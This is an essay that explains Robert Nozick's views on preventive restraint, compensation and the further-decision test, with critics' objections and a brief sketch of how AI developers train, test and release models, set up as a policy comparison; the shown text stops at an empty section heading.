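# Preventive Restraint in Nozick and the Case of AI Developers

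## How does Nozick's theory handle acts that might harm others?

Preventive restraint is any restriction on a person meant to lower the risk that he will violate other people's rights. It can be as mild as a duty to report to the police every week or as severe as confinement. Confining someone for a predicted crime rather than a committed one is called preventive detention. The American philosopher Robert Nozick discussed preventive restraint in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974, pp. 142–146). He doubted that it is permissible to restrain people merely because they are likely to do wrong, but he thought it permissible to stop some dangerous acts before they cause harm. The same question now arises about companies that build artificial intelligence, since some proposals would limit the training of powerful AI models before any such model has hurt anyone. Nozick wrote nothing about AI developers,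 so applying his reasoning to them requires inference.

His five pages lean on a theory of rights and risk that takes up most of the first part of the book.

### Rights and boundaries

Nozick was a libertarian who held that the only justifiable state is a minimal one, which protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces their contracts (p. ix). He starts from rights that people hold independently of any government or social contract. He treats these rights as side constraints, which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, however good. Suppose a mob enraged by a crime will kill and burn its way through part of a town unless someone is punished. A person who wanted only to minimize rights violations would have a reason to punish a man he knows to be innocent. Nozick holds that he may not, even though worse violations will follow (pp. 28–30). His reason is that people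 lead separate lives. When one man loses something for the benefit of others, there is no larger being whose overall gain makes up for his loss (pp. 32–33). In a footnote, Nozick mentions the question of whether a right might still give way to prevent "catastrophic moral horror", but he hopes to avoid answering it (p. 30).

Vallentyne (2011), in *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice*, agrees that people are separate and that this is a good reason to think they have rights of some kind, but he doubts that it shows those rights are nearly absolute. Strong rights that occasionally give way would also respect people's separateness. He suggests, for example, that perhaps I may take your gun without asking if that will protect ten innocent people from a murderer. Much of Nozick's trouble with risk comes from making rights nearly absolute, so early intervention is easier to defend if Vallentyne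 is right.

Nozick pictures a person's rights as a line around him in "moral space" (p. 57). A boundary crossing is an act that enters the area inside the line without his consent. With consent there is no wrong, which is why boxers may hit each other. One would expect a theory like this to forbid every crossing, and it does not. Nozick asks why anyone should prohibit a crossing at all, if the victim gets full compensation, meaning enough to leave him no worse off than if the act had never happened. (To prohibit an act, roughly, is to punish people for it on top of making them pay for the damage.)

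Nozick gives several reasons against allowing people to harm others as long as they pay compensation. Payment that merely restores the victim leaves the whole gain with the person who caused the harm, whereas a bargain struck beforehand would have divided it (pp. 63–65). Some injuries are also too severe for any payment to compensate. Finally, allowing assault in exchange for compensation would cause fear. A man who hears that somebody collected $2,000 for a broken arm may think that person lucky, but if a stranger tells him, "I may break your arm next month, and I will pay you $2,000 if I do," he will spend the month afraid. Many people who were never attacked would live with this fear, and nobody would compensate them (pp. 65–69).

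Prohibiting every crossing would go too far, though, because it would punish people for accidents. An actor also sometimes cannot find the person whose consent he needs, or could find him only at a cost greater than the act is worth (pp. 71–73). Nozick therefore permits some crossings that frighten nobody, if the people who make them pay compensation afterwards. He admits that he cannot say exactly how many crossings fall into this class.

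The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* describes this oddity in legal terms. A property rule requires others to get your consent before they touch what is yours, while a liability rule lets them go ahead if they compensate you for the loss. The rights at the start of the book look like property rules, but by chapter 4 they have become liability rules, except where proper compensation is impossible or very difficult. Nozick himself remarks that a system that lets people cross others' boundaries if they pay compensation uses people as means (p. 71), which side constraints are meant to rule out. He still needs this weaker version of rights, because his account of when people may interfere with a dangerous person depends on compensation.

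### Acts that only might cross a boundary

The acts discussed so far cross a boundary, but most dangerous acts only might cross one. Driving, mining and running trains all expose other people to a risk of harm, and on most days they harm no one.

A theory that adds up benefits and harms can handle risky acts by multiplying each harm by its probability. Risk is harder for a theory of side constraints such as Nozick's. If my right not to be killed ruled out every act with some chance of killing me, nobody could drive past my house. If it ruled out only the acts that do kill me, a man who fired at me and missed would not have violated it. Nozick could find no principled cutoff between these extremes, because the natural-rights tradition counts even the theft of a penny or a pin as a violation and so gives no minimum quantity of harm to measure risks against (pp. 74–75). Small risks can also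 add up, so that a hundred acts, each too unlikely to hurt anyone to cause worry, may together cause alarm for which no one person is responsible (pp. 73–74).

In place of a cutoff he lists three ways to treat a risky act (pp. 75–76):

1. Prohibit it, and punish whoever does it, even if he pays for the damage or turns out to have done none.
2. Permit it, provided the actor pays the people whose boundaries it actually crosses.
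3. Permit it, provided the actor pays everyone who ran the risk, whether or not harm came to them.

Suppose a quarry blasts near a village of a hundred houses and one day sends a rock through a roof. Under the first rule, the owner faces punishment for blasting, whether or not a rock hits anything. Under the second, he pays for the one damaged roof, and under the third, he owes compensation to all hundred households.

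Nozick thinks the third rule is the fairest, at least where people know of the risk and fear it, because imposing the risk is then plausibly a boundary crossing in itself. But working out what risk each act imposed on each person would be enormously expensive. The second rule is far cheaper to run, but when a victim dies, the payment comes too late for them to use it. Nozick's remedy is to let people sell the right to collect for their own deaths to a company that buys such claims, so that each gets a little money while alive (p. 77). He also considers the legal scholar Charles Fried's proposal that everyone permit everyone else to impose the normal risks of life in exchange for the same permission. This works tolerably well for adults, but a child who dies of such a risk never had the chance to impose a comparable one in return.

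None of these rules is best in every case. Prohibition suits acts that people would fear even if they were sure to be compensated, and the choice between the other two depends largely on cost. Both permissive rules also assume that the actor can pay, but many people have neither the savings nor the insurance to do so.

### The epileptic driver

Nozick illustrates the problem with the example of an epileptic who wants to drive (pp. 78–79). The man may drive all his life without hurting anyone, so forbidding him may prevent no harm, and nobody can tell in advance whether it will. Yet he is more dangerous at the wheel than most drivers, and others on the road have some claim not to be exposed to that risk. In a society built around the car, a ban would be a serious hardship for him.

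Nozick lets others forbid the man to drive, but requires them to compensate him. Under his principle of compensation, people who forbid merely risky acts to make themselves safer must make up for the disadvantages they impose on those they forbid (pp. 82–83). He raises the obvious objection that either the others have a right to stop the man, and so owe him nothing, or they have no such right and ought to leave him alone. He answers that a right can be conditional, and that people have this one only if they provide the compensation (p. 83).

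How much the people who impose a ban owe depends on what Nozick means by "disadvantage". A ban disadvantages a man only if it leaves him worse off compared with the normal situation, not just worse off than he would have been without it (p. 82). Nearly everybody drives, so a man who may not drive is disadvantaged in getting to work, seeing friends and buying food. Nozick means the rule to deny compensation to someone who wants to play Russian roulette on his neighbours, or to a manufacturer who merely loses his most profitable process.

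In Nozick's view, those who forbid the epileptic to drive owe him only the difference between the cost of taking taxis and what he would have spent buying, insuring, fuelling and repairing a car (p. 111). If taxis cost him, say, $6,000 a year and a car would have cost him $4,500, they owe him $1,500 a year.

Nozick never produced the theory of disadvantage that the principle calls for, and he says he is not completely comfortable using a principle in this state (p. 87). Handfield's *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance* reconstructs part of the theory from the way Nozick uses the term. On this reading, disadvantage must be measured objectively, by how much a loss would set back people in general rather than how much this particular person minded. An epileptic who loved driving above everything else would get his fare money and nothing for the lost pleasure. That seems right as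 an account of the text, but it is less clear that the result is fair to the epileptic. Handfield, who argues for objective payment himself, concedes that he has no fully satisfactory answer to someone who complains that the general measure undercompensates him.

### Unreliable private justice

The most important ban in the book is on the private punishment of wrongs. Nozick imagines people living without a state, as John Locke had in the seventeenth century. Each person may punish those who wrong him, but people judge their own cases badly and punish too harshly, which leads to feuds (pp. 11–12). So they hire protective agencies, firms that defend their clients, decide disputes and punish offenders. When clients of different agencies quarrel, the agencies must either fight or agree on common courts. Either way, a single agency or a federation of agencies ends up dominant in each territory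 (pp. 15–17).

A few people, the independents, decline to join and go on enforcing their own rights. Suppose one of them, who settles questions of guilt by reading tea leaves, believes that a client of the dominant agency has robbed him. May the agency stop him before he acts? It could wait, check his verdict afterwards and make him pay if he was wrong, but by then he may have maimed or killed an innocent person (pp. 55–56).

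Nozick says that the agency may stop the tea-leaf reader, and offers two grounds. First, a man who punishes by an unreliable method endangers others even when he happens to get the right culprit, so the agency may treat him as it treats anyone else who does something dangerous (p. 105). Second, everyone knows that punishing a person violates his rights unless he is guilty, so nobody may punish until he has made sure of the guilt from the best position he can feasibly reach (pp. 106–107). The agency may therefore penalise the tea-leaf reader even if its client did commit the robbery. But it has no ground to ban a method that is only slightly more prone to error than its own (pp. 97–98).

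The agency claims no special right here, since anyone may resist an unreliable procedure. But only the agency is strong enough to enforce its judgment, which gives it a de facto monopoly (pp. 108–109). Independents who can no longer threaten to punish the agency's clients are left vulnerable to them, so the principle of compensation requires the agency to make up for this disadvantage. The cheapest way is to protect the independents against those clients, at a reduced fee if they cannot afford the full one (pp. 110–113). Nozick holds that an agency that does this is a minimal state and has arisen without violating anyone's rights.

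Both grounds have critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the objection to the argument from knowledge that punishing a guilty man on poor evidence may be wrong without violating his rights, and if it violates no right, it is unclear why anyone may forbid it. Vallentyne thinks the ban is simply mistaken. He argues that if a client attacks an independent, what matters is whether the independent's defence is necessary and proportionate, not what the agency thinks of his procedures. That seems correct for a fight in progress, but it is a weaker objection to a ban on punishment after the event, when guilt is no longer obvious to everyone. The dispute bears directly on preventive restraint because the ban is itself preventive and restricts people who might never have punished an innocent person.

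### How a developer makes an AI model

An AI developer's work also has a point at which harm might or might not follow, and where that point lies depends on the stage of the work. The work begins with a training run, the computation that produces the model. Over weeks or months, thousands of specialised chips adjust a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model can predict text and carry out tasks well. In the later phases, the model often practises on problems, for instance by writing programs and running them.

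The developer's staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, then test what the model can do and whether it behaves dangerously, though developers also test models that are still in training. The company may next use the model internally, to write software or help with research, before the public has heard of it. Finally, the company may choose to release the model. Deployment covers both internal use and release.

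A company that releases a model can keep the weights on its own computers and sell access, which lets it watch for misuse and withdraw the model later. Or it can publish the weights, a practice known as open weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run or alter the model, and the company cannot recall the copies.

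## What did Nozick say about restraining people likely to do harm?

Nozick discusses preventive restraint at the end of his case for the minimal state. He has just argued that the dominant agency may ban unreliable private punishment if it compensates the people who can no longer carry it out. The same reasoning might seem to let the public lock up anyone who looks dangerous. The evidence against such a person may include his past crimes.

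Nozick also discusses restraints milder than confinement, such as weekly reporting, bans on being in certain places at certain hours, and gun control laws (p. 142). These raise the same difficulty as imprisonment, since most people under a curfew or a gun law would never have hurt anyone. He leaves out laws against publishing the plans of bank alarm systems, presumably because the publisher is not the person expected to rob the bank.

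The argument on pp. 142–146 runs roughly as follows:

1. Preventive restraint stops people from doing things that might have turned out to be harmless.
2. Every legal system that bans private punishment does the same.
3. So anyone who thinks a just legal system is possible cannot call preventive restraint unjust merely because it may stop harmless conduct.
4. There may be a better ground for calling it unjust. If the feared wrong depends on a decision that the person has not yet made, nobody may restrain him.
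5. If no such decision remains, because he is viewed as a mechanism already set in operation, restraint may be legitimate.
6. Even then, those who restrain him for their own safety must compensate him for the disadvantages they impose.
7. Adequate compensation for confinement would be very hard to provide. Few people, if any, are therefore left whom the public may preventively restrain.

### The comparison with legal systems

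The comparison is aimed at people who object to preventive restraint because the restrained person might have done no harm. The agency stops the tea-leaf reader even though he might have picked the right culprit every time. Someone who accepts that cannot reject a curfew just because the man under it might have done no harm.

Nozick claims that all legal systems that forbid private justice presuppose the legitimacy of prevention, but he qualifies this in an endnote. The legal scholar Alan Dershowitz had reminded him that there might be reasons for the ban that have nothing to do with prevention. Nozick concedes that if any of those reasons held up, his claim about all such systems would be wrong (p. 344).

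Nozick may have supplied such a reason himself. One of his two grounds for the ban was that nobody may punish until he has made sure of the other person's guilt. On that ground, the tea-leaf reader already does wrong when he punishes in ignorance, so the agency that stops him is preventing a wrong as well as reducing a danger. Forbidding a kind of act also differs from confining a person. The tea-leaf reader may do anything except punish people, whereas a man in preventive detention loses his harmless activities along with the dangerous ones. The comparison therefore fits gun control much better than confinement.

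Nozick concludes only that he does not know whether preventive restraints can be distinguished, on grounds of justice, from the other danger-reducing prohibitions that legal systems depend on (pp. 142–143).

### People viewed as mechanisms

Nozick does suggest what might distinguish them. Earlier in the chapter, while discussing when one country may attack another first, he contrasted harm that will follow from what someone has already done with harm that will follow only if that person later decides to do wrong. This distinction can be called the further-decision test.

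Suppose analysts give a man just out of prison a forty per cent chance of assaulting someone within a year. He would have to decide to commit the assault, and he has not yet done so. In the firmest sentence of his discussion, Nozick calls restraint in such a case "illegitimate and impermissible" (p. 143).

The exception covers people who are "viewed merely as mechanisms now set into operation" and incapable of making a future decision. A man who lashes out at whoever is near him during seizures would fit this description, because no decision comes between his condition and the harm. Nozick adds, in brackets and with a question mark, people viewed as incapable of deciding against acting wrongly. A compulsive arsonist does make decisions, such as when to buy matches, but he may be unable to decide to stop. Including such people could widen the exception a good deal, depending on how many offenders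 count as unable to resist.

Nozick writes only that restraint of such people "possibly will seem legitimate", and that other considerations may still rule it out. He does not claim that anyone really is a mechanism, or say who would be entitled to judge. This gap is serious because officials who want to detain someone have a motive to describe him as unable to control himself. They may also be tempted to do so when they can confidently forecast what he will do, but a predictable person can still be capable of choosing, just as someone who has voted for the same party for forty years can still vote for another.

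Nozick does not fully commit to this prohibition. In a footnote, he asks, but does not answer, whether it would still hold if the restrainers paid full compensation, leaving the person at least as well off as he would have been at liberty (p. 143). If it would not, the public could confine people who have made no decision to do wrong, as long as it paid them enough. Nozick cannot easily dismiss that possibility, because his theory already allows some boundary crossings in return for compensation. The principle behind the prohibition is also provisional. He introduces it with "Perhaps the principle is something like this", then sketches stricter and looser versions without choosing among them (pp. 127–128).

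### The resort

Nozick next supposes that preventive restraint cannot be distinguished from the prohibitions underlying legal systems, and that the danger is great enough to justify restraining people. The principle of compensation still applies, because the restrained person, like the epileptic driver, might never have harmed anyone (p. 143).

Nozick thinks it is easy to compensate people for a small requirement, and that the public should perhaps pay them something even where the requirement does not amount to a disadvantage. A curfew would call for substantial payment. He thinks it will be almost impossible to compensate someone who is locked up, and the only way he can imagine is for the public to set aside a pleasant area, fenced and guarded, with resort hotels and recreational facilities (pp. 143–144).

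Nozick says the centre might charge residents for their keep, but no more than they normally spent on rent and food. It could not charge anyone who had lost their income because of confinement, since the fee would use up their savings.

Nozick proposes judging whether a place of detention is good enough by watching whether people try to get sent there. If a number of them do, it is more than luxurious enough. In a footnote he considers whether something less attractive would do, since the public owes compensation only for disadvantages and not for every loss. He doubts it, because detention hampers people in so many activities that detainees probably deserve full compensation, and perhaps only a place that attracts some people is sure to compensate everyone in it (p. 144).

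Nozick also raises difficulties that he leaves unsolved. Removal from society would harm some people more than others; a mother of small children would presumably lose more than a recluse. Every resident would have to live among people whom the authorities had judged dangerous. This might violate the residents' rights, and it is unclear whether better accommodation could make up for the added danger.

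Nozick describes such centres to show what supporters of preventive detention "must think about and be willing to countenance and pay for" (p. 144), and says he is not proposing them. Detention seems inexpensive to the public when the detained go uncompensated. Suppose a town uses a forecast to identify ten people for detention, one of whom would otherwise commit a serious assault this year. If the town must spend $100,000 on each of them, it will pay a million dollars to prevent one assault, and it may decide to spend the money on street lighting and police patrols instead. Nozick expects the duty to pay compensation to seriously limit the use of preventive detention, and he condemns outright any scheme that doesn't provide adequate compensation.

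A duty to pay for restraint does not forbid it, and a rich and frightened public might think the million dollars well spent. Nozick relies on both the further-decision test and the expense when he concludes that there is "little, if any, scope for legitimate preventive restraint" (p. 144). The test protects most people, and the expense discourages restraint of the rest. Neither rules out every case, which is presumably why he wrote "little, if any" and not "none".

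A footnote about poor societies also shows that Nozick did not mean a flat ban. He says that a community of subsistence farmers who cannot afford compensation may still restrain people who would be very dangerous if left free, provided the others give up enough to bring their own position down to about the level of those they restrain (p. 146). For example, ten farmers might each grow a hundred sacks of grain a year and need all of it. Confining one of them cuts his harvest to fifty. If each of the other nine gives him five sacks, all ten end up with ninety-five.

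The calculation is harder when people start from different levels. Nozick mentions bringing everyone to the same absolute position, lowering everyone by the same amount, and lowering everyone by the same percentage. He says the first may be unreasonably strong, since some of the unrestrained may start off quite rich, but he does not pursue the question further.

### Why the public need not pay the asking price

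Nozick does not require that people be hired to accept restraint at a price they agree to, though that might seem fairer. Suppose a curfew would cost a man $300 a week in lost night shifts, while his neighbours value the extra safety at $2,000. In an ordinary sale, the two sides would settle on a price between these figures, but Nozick gives the man no claim to any of the $1,700 difference (p. 145).

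Nozick's reason comes from his earlier discussion of what he calls productive exchange. Someone who buys bread is better off than if the baker had never existed, but someone who pays another person not to hurt him is no better off than if that person had never existed. The person paid has therefore provided nothing for which he could fairly charge a profit (pp. 84–86). Nozick gives the example of a writer whose research uncovers a secret. The writer may charge the person concerned for leaving it out of the book, but no more than the royalties he would lose by doing so, even if that person would pay more.

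Nozick adds that only the dangerous man can sell his own restraint. Since nobody can undercut him, he could charge a monopoly price, and Nozick sees no reason to allow this. The case changes a little if the public wants only to bring the total danger below some level. Then it need not restrain everybody, so the people it might restrain would have some reason to compete on price.

This is convincing for a man who would otherwise attack his neighbours, but less so for a harmless man, and the public cannot tell them apart. A harmless man under curfew loses his evenings because other people have misjudged him, and he cannot refuse the terms. The example of the writer also supports more compensation than Nozick wants, since the writer recovers his whole loss. Nozick still has to explain why a restrained person may get less.

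### A right that depends on payment

The objection to compensating the epileptic driver is that people either have a right to stop him and owe him nothing, or have no right to stop him. It is stronger for preventive confinement, which takes much more from a person than a driving ban does. Nozick called this dilemma "too short" (p. 83) and replied that a right to stop someone can depend on compensating him. For confinement, that reply has to justify a much greater loss.

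Nozick explains why the payment may fall short of the full loss by appealing to two weighty considerations. One is that the man is dangerous, which by itself would favour restraining him and paying nothing. The other is that he might live at liberty without harming anyone, which by itself would favour full compensation. Nozick thinks that payment for disadvantages is itself the correct position, the "(moral) vector resultant" of the two considerations (p. 146), and not a compromise we adopt because we do not know which of the other two positions is correct. The phrase compares the considerations to forces, like a wind and a current that push a boat in different directions so that it travels along a line between them.

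Some rights are conditional. In many countries, for example, the government may take a house to build a road only if it pays the owner. So Nozick is right that the dilemma leaves out a possibility. But his image of forces does not establish whether the public has a conditional right to confine people, because he offers no way to measure either force. The image is also surprising in a book that starts from side constraints, because it combines the danger to some people with the liberty of another to reach an answer in the middle. A reader who accepts this for restraint may wonder why rights should not be open to the same kind of compromise in other cases.

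The reply gives even less help to anyone who wants to confine a person whose wrongdoing depends on a decision he has not made. Nozick has already said that restraining such a person is impermissible, so compensating him would not give anyone the right to confine him, unless full compensation would make the restraint permissible, a question Nozick leaves unanswered.

### Pleasant confinement and the incentive to offend

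The Israeli philosopher Saul Smilansky arrived at something very like the resort from a different starting point. In *Hard Determinism and Punishment* (2011), he addressed hard determinists, who hold that causes outside our control determine what we do and that nobody therefore deserves punishment. Hard determinists would still have to keep violent people apart from everyone else. But if these people do not deserve confinement, society wrongs them by confining them and must compensate them. The law professor Kimberly Ferzan, reviewing the paper for the online journal Jotwell, quotes Smilansky as saying that the places that hold them would need "to resemble five-star hotels". He calls this treatment "funishment".

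He means it as a refutation. Comfortable confinement deters nobody, and some people would commit crimes to get in. Law-abiding citizens would pay for the hotels and also suffer more crime, so hard determinism would be self-defeating in practice.

Ferzan points out that the same demands would arise if society gave up criminal law and incapacitated dangerous people in advance. That is close to the situation Nozick describes, and Smilansky's premise is much easier to accept there, because almost anyone will agree that a man who has committed no crime does not deserve prison, whereas only a hard determinist, or someone close to that view, would think the same of a convicted murderer. Smilansky (2024), in *Free Will Denialism as a Dangerous Gamble*, argues that we should treat everyone as innocent until his own free actions make him guilty. A person in purely preventive detention is still innocent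 by that standard, whatever the truth about free will.

Nozick would take people trying to get into the resort as evidence that the compensation is sufficient, while Smilansky would take it as evidence that the system has failed. Vilhauer, in *Deontology and Deterrence for Free Will Deniers*, finds the same problem in quarantine, where people have also done nothing to deserve isolation. During the Ebola epidemic of 2014, some commentators proposed paying substantial sums to people in quarantine. Vilhauer notes that large enough payments might have tempted the very poor, or old people hoping to leave something to their great-grandchildren, to expose themselves to the virus. He concludes that a quarantine works only if it is unattractive enough to keep healthy people from seeking it out.

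Nozick can deter crime better than the hard determinist can, because he keeps ordinary punishment. The state can imprison someone who robs a bank hoping to be sent to the resort. But people outside the resort still have an incentive to seem dangerous. Past crimes may count as evidence of dangerousness, so a man might commit a minor assault, serve a short sentence and hope the authorities then judge him too dangerous to release. This incentive grows as the resort comes closer to compensating its residents by Nozick's own measure.

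In *Skepticism and Sanction*, Neil Levy (2012) argues that people who reject moral responsibility are not committed to compensating offenders in full, and that even full compensation would cost far less than Smilansky supposes. He claims that the criminal justice system such sceptics should support might be much cheaper than the present one and do much less social and moral harm.

Levy writes about convicted offenders, but both of his points also apply to the resort. Nozick's general rule also requires less than full compensation, although he suspected that detention was severe enough to require the full amount. The point about cost matters more, because if decent confinement were affordable, the duty to pay for it would deter the public less than Nozick expected, and his scepticism would depend almost entirely on the further-decision test.

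### Preventive custody for terrorist suspects

Leese, a security researcher in Zurich, used Nozick's argument in 2017 to oppose preventive custody in counterterrorism. His example was the Berlin attack of December 2016 and the political debate that followed over whether the state could detain potential terrorists before they did anything. On Leese's reading of Nozick, the state is only a collection of individuals with inviolable rights and has no moral legitimacy of its own, so it must not violate anyone's rights for the common good. He combines this with Nozick's emphasis on free will, which implies that human decisions are unpredictable. He presents the result as a moral "fail-safe" in debates that otherwise draw on just war theory and utilitarianism.

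The text supports his view of the state, because Nozick gives the state no rights that individuals lack (p. 133), so officials cannot justify custody by appealing to a special power of government. It also supports the general direction of his argument, since keeping suspects in ordinary cells without payment would violate the compensation requirement even if nothing else were wrong with it.

The appeal to unpredictability fits Nozick less well. He builds a prediction into his definition of preventive detention and never disputes its accuracy. His objection rests on the fact that the person has not yet decided, and in his discussion of war he denies that the line depends on how probable the attack is (pp. 126–127). In practice, better forecasting would therefore weaken an objection based on unpredictability but not Nozick's.

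"Fail-safe" also suggests something more secure than Nozick offers, given the exception for people viewed as mechanisms and the open question about full compensation. His argument also leaves some suspects unprotected. He allows people to prohibit a planned prelude, an act harmless in itself that someone does as a step in a wrong he already intends (p. 127). If a man has resolved to drive a lorry into a crowd and goes to rent one for the purpose, the police may stop him at the rental desk. Another man may share his opinions and read the same websites without having decided to attack anyone. A law allowing custody of "potential terrorists" could cover both men, but Nozick's argument protects only the second.

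## Why does a further decision to do wrong matter?

Nozick worked out the further-decision test about fifteen pages before he applied it to preventive restraint (pp. 126–130). He had argued that a dominant protective agency may ban risky private punishment. A critic could reply that the same argument lets the agency stop people from joining a competitor, since a strong competitor is dangerous too. Nozick needed a reason why the agency may stop the tea-leaf reader but not the growth of its rivals, and he looked for it in the ethics of war.

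### Striking first

On the usual view, country X may attack country Y first if Y is about to attack, or if Y has announced that it will attack once its forces reach a certain strength. X may not attack merely because Y is getting stronger and might use its strength later. The obvious explanation is that war is much more likely when Y is about to attack. Nozick tests this explanation by supposing that war is equally likely in both cases.

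Suppose that Y is arming, and experts from neutral countries estimate a one in five chance that it will attack X within ten years. Suppose instead that Y's laboratories have just produced a device with a one in five chance of conquering X and a four in five chance of doing nothing. Y is committed to using it in a week, and the countdown has begun. Nozick thinks that X may attack to stop the countdown, or may threaten to attack unless Y dismantles the device within two days. He thinks X may not attack Y for arming, although the chance of disaster is the same. He also imagines Y spinning a roulette wheel with a one in forty chance of inflicting the damage of war on X. X may defend itself against the wheel, but may not attack an arming Y that is equally likely to do the damage.

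Urgency does not seem to explain the difference, even though the device will go off in a week while the arming country may take ten years. If Y had started a ten-year timer that it could not stop, X could surely still disable the device in the first year.

Nozick explains the difference with the further-decision test. Once Y has spun the wheel, Y doesn't have to do anything more, and Y has caused any damage that follows. Arming puts Y in a better position to attack and may make Y more likely to decide to attack, but there will be no war unless Y makes that decision. Probability still matters, because Nozick lets others prohibit a completed act only if it makes a dangerous boundary crossing likely enough.

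### The planned prelude and three principles

Nozick first suggests that nobody may prohibit an act that can cause harm only if the person later makes another major decision to do wrong (p. 127). To apply this, we imagine that the person has irrevocably decided against the later wrong and ask whether the act would still be dangerous. Spinning the wheel would be dangerous, but buying tanks would not be if the buyer were certain never to attack. Others may nevertheless prohibit an act that the person plans as a step toward a later wrong, because the person is already acting on a wrong intention.

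He then sketches three more exact principles (p. 128). Suppose an accountant decides on Monday to steal from a client. On Tuesday she opens a bank account to receive the money. At five o'clock on Friday she schedules a transfer for midnight, which she can cancel until eleven. The principles, from the strictest limit on interference to the weakest, give different answers about what others may prohibit:

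1. Others may prohibit only letting the last clear chance to reverse the final wrong decision go by. The accountant does this at eleven on Friday, when she fails to cancel.
2. Others may prohibit only the last wrong decision needed to produce the wrong. She makes it at five on Friday, when she schedules the transfer.
3. Others may prohibit any wrong decision and any act that carries it out, as well as dangerous acts that need no further wrong decision. This covers opening the account on Tuesday, because she opens it in order to steal.

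If she had opened the same account to save for a holiday, and had not thought of stealing until Thursday, none of the principles would let anyone forbid her to open it, even if having the account made the theft easier and more tempting.

Nozick could leave open which of the three principles is right, because even the weakest prevents an agency from forbidding people to join its rivals. For preventive restraint, the choice matters a good deal. Only the weakest principle lets the police stop the would-be attacker at the lorry rental desk. Under either of the stricter principles, they would have to wait until he was about to drive into the crowd. Few people would accept that, and only the weakest principle would be workable for a real police force.

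A person may need to maintain a decision after making it. Between five and eleven the accountant can still change her mind, just as Y can call off its countdown. In a footnote, Nozick groups such processes with acts that need no further decision, because the harm depends on no significant new choice, even if the person must reaffirm an old one (p. 127). If the bank messages the accountant at nine asking her to confirm the transfer, and she does, she is only reaffirming the decision she made on Monday.

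He adds that in these cases the difference between punishing a prohibited act and preventing harm in advance "wobbles". If the police arrest the accountant at nine, it may be impossible to say whether they are punishing her for scheduling a theft or preventing the theft.

The footnote leaves a hard question about old and vague intentions. A man may have sworn ten years ago to take revenge on an enemy one day, and may renew the oath every New Year. If he then buys a knife, Nozick gives no rule for telling whether he is reaffirming his old decision or making a new one.

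### Other people's decisions

The test concerns decisions that the restrained person himself has yet to make. Harm may also depend on someone else's decision. Suppose a gang leader tells a follower to beat up a shopkeeper, and the follower, who could have refused, does it. Some people think the follower's free choice relieves the leader of responsibility.

Nozick thinks this view may rest on a mistaken picture, in which each act carries a fixed amount of responsibility (pp. 129–130). The follower deserves the full punishment for the beating, so on this picture punishing him uses up all the responsibility. But when two people murder a third together, each may receive the full sentence that a lone murderer would get. "Responsibility is not a bucket", he writes, in which less remains once some has been handed out.

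The gang leader may therefore be as punishable as his follower. The leader has already done his part and no longer controls what follows, like a commander whose soldiers obey an order to attack. Nozick also suggests that trying to get someone else to do wrong may be wrong in itself, in which case the test never protected it. In an endnote he applies the idea to universities, which he thinks might discipline a professor for deliberately getting students to do things for which the university could punish both students and staff (p. 342). He is more doubtful about people who merely make wrongdoing easier for others, such as someone who publishes the plans of a bank's alarm system.

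### Choice and chance

Nozick says he need not supply a theory of why a person's own future choice should protect him from interference when a spinning wheel does not (p. 129), so a defender has to assemble one from the rest of the book. Earlier, Nozick tentatively connects rights with a person's ability to shape his life according to some overall conception of how he wants to live (pp. 48–50). Someone with that ability can consider doing wrong and refuse. If others lock him up because he will probably do wrong, they take away his chance to refuse and confine him for a wrong he has not chosen. Stopping the wheel takes away no such chance, because the person who spun it has already made his choice.

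Unlike a wheel, a decision-maker can also respond to reasons. X can warn Y, bargain with it, or threaten to retaliate, and Y may decide not to attack. While Y is still deciding, X can usually try something else before using force.

Still, a one in five chance of conquest is just as bad for X whether it comes from a device or from a government that has yet to decide. Anyone who defends the distinction has to say that people must put up with some dangers because others are entitled to make their own decisions. In return, X too may build up its army without being attacked for it, and it may defend itself once Y decides on war, though by then it may be too weak to do so.

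A more serious objection is that some choices are highly predictable. Suppose a man has driven home drunk from the same pub on each of the last 150 Fridays. This Friday he has parked outside and is walking in sober. Everyone who knows him can guess how he will get home. Yet if he has not decided to drive, his neighbours are not allowed to take his keys, while X is allowed to go to war over a wheel with one chance in forty of doing harm. It is hard to believe that respect for choice requires the neighbours to wait when he is almost certain to drive drunk.

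The test can deal with many cases of this kind. The man may have parked there intending to drive home however much he drank. If so, he has already made the wrong decision, and parking there is part of his plan. Or he may lose the ability to stop himself after the third pint, so that drinking it with the keys in his pocket is itself dangerous, even without a further wrong decision. People with settled plans or compulsions are often easy to predict, and the test does not protect them as it protects people who are still undecided.

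But suppose that every week the man sincerely means to take a taxi, is able to, and changes his mind at closing time. A defender may say that we would blame him for driving, which would be fair only if he were free to do otherwise. That is true, but his freedom to choose does not show that everyone else must wait for him to choose. The neighbours may take precautions that do not infringe his rights, such as asking the police to watch the road.

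The test also doesn't depend on how much a restraint burdens the person. It rules out taking the man's keys for an evening and confining him for a year for the same reason, although the first would burden him far less. Respect for people's ability to choose otherwise seems to support a strong presumption against restraint, one that is harder to overcome the more severe the restraint is, but it is less clear that it supports an absolute bar.

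### Bans on possession

Most countries ban or license the possession of some dangerous things, and the further-decision test explains only part of this. Old dynamite can explode by itself, a leopard can escape, and a flask of virus can leak. Keeping such things endangers the neighbours even if the owner would never hurt anyone on purpose, so they may forbid it if they compensate him for any disadvantage this causes him. But a pistol in a locked drawer is very unlikely to hurt anyone until somebody decides to fire it. The risk of accidents may justify rules about storage and training, but not obviously a ban.

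The test can also explain laws against possessing something with intent to commit a crime, since acquiring the thing is then a planned step toward the crime. But many possession laws apply even to people who have no such plan.

The gap is clearest with weapons of extreme power. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, imagines a Professor Evil who designs a machine that will destroy reality at the press of a button. If the professor built it to use it, others may stop him under the weakest of the three principles. But suppose a mild hobbyist built the same machine out of curiosity and has no intention of pressing the button. Provided the machine cannot go off by accident, the test does not justify taking it from him, and hardly anyone will accept that result. Warren notes that natural-rights theorists disagree about whether preventing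 an imminent catastrophe can justify overriding rights. If it can, taking the machine would be justified, but as an exception to the test rather than an application of it.

A defender might appeal instead to fear, which Nozick elsewhere treats as a ground for prohibiting acts. The hobbyist's neighbours would be afraid, but of a decision he has not made, just as X fears a decision Y has not made when Y buys tanks. If that kind of fear were enough to justify prohibition, the test would not protect anyone whose neighbours feared what he might decide to do.

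### Risks that add up

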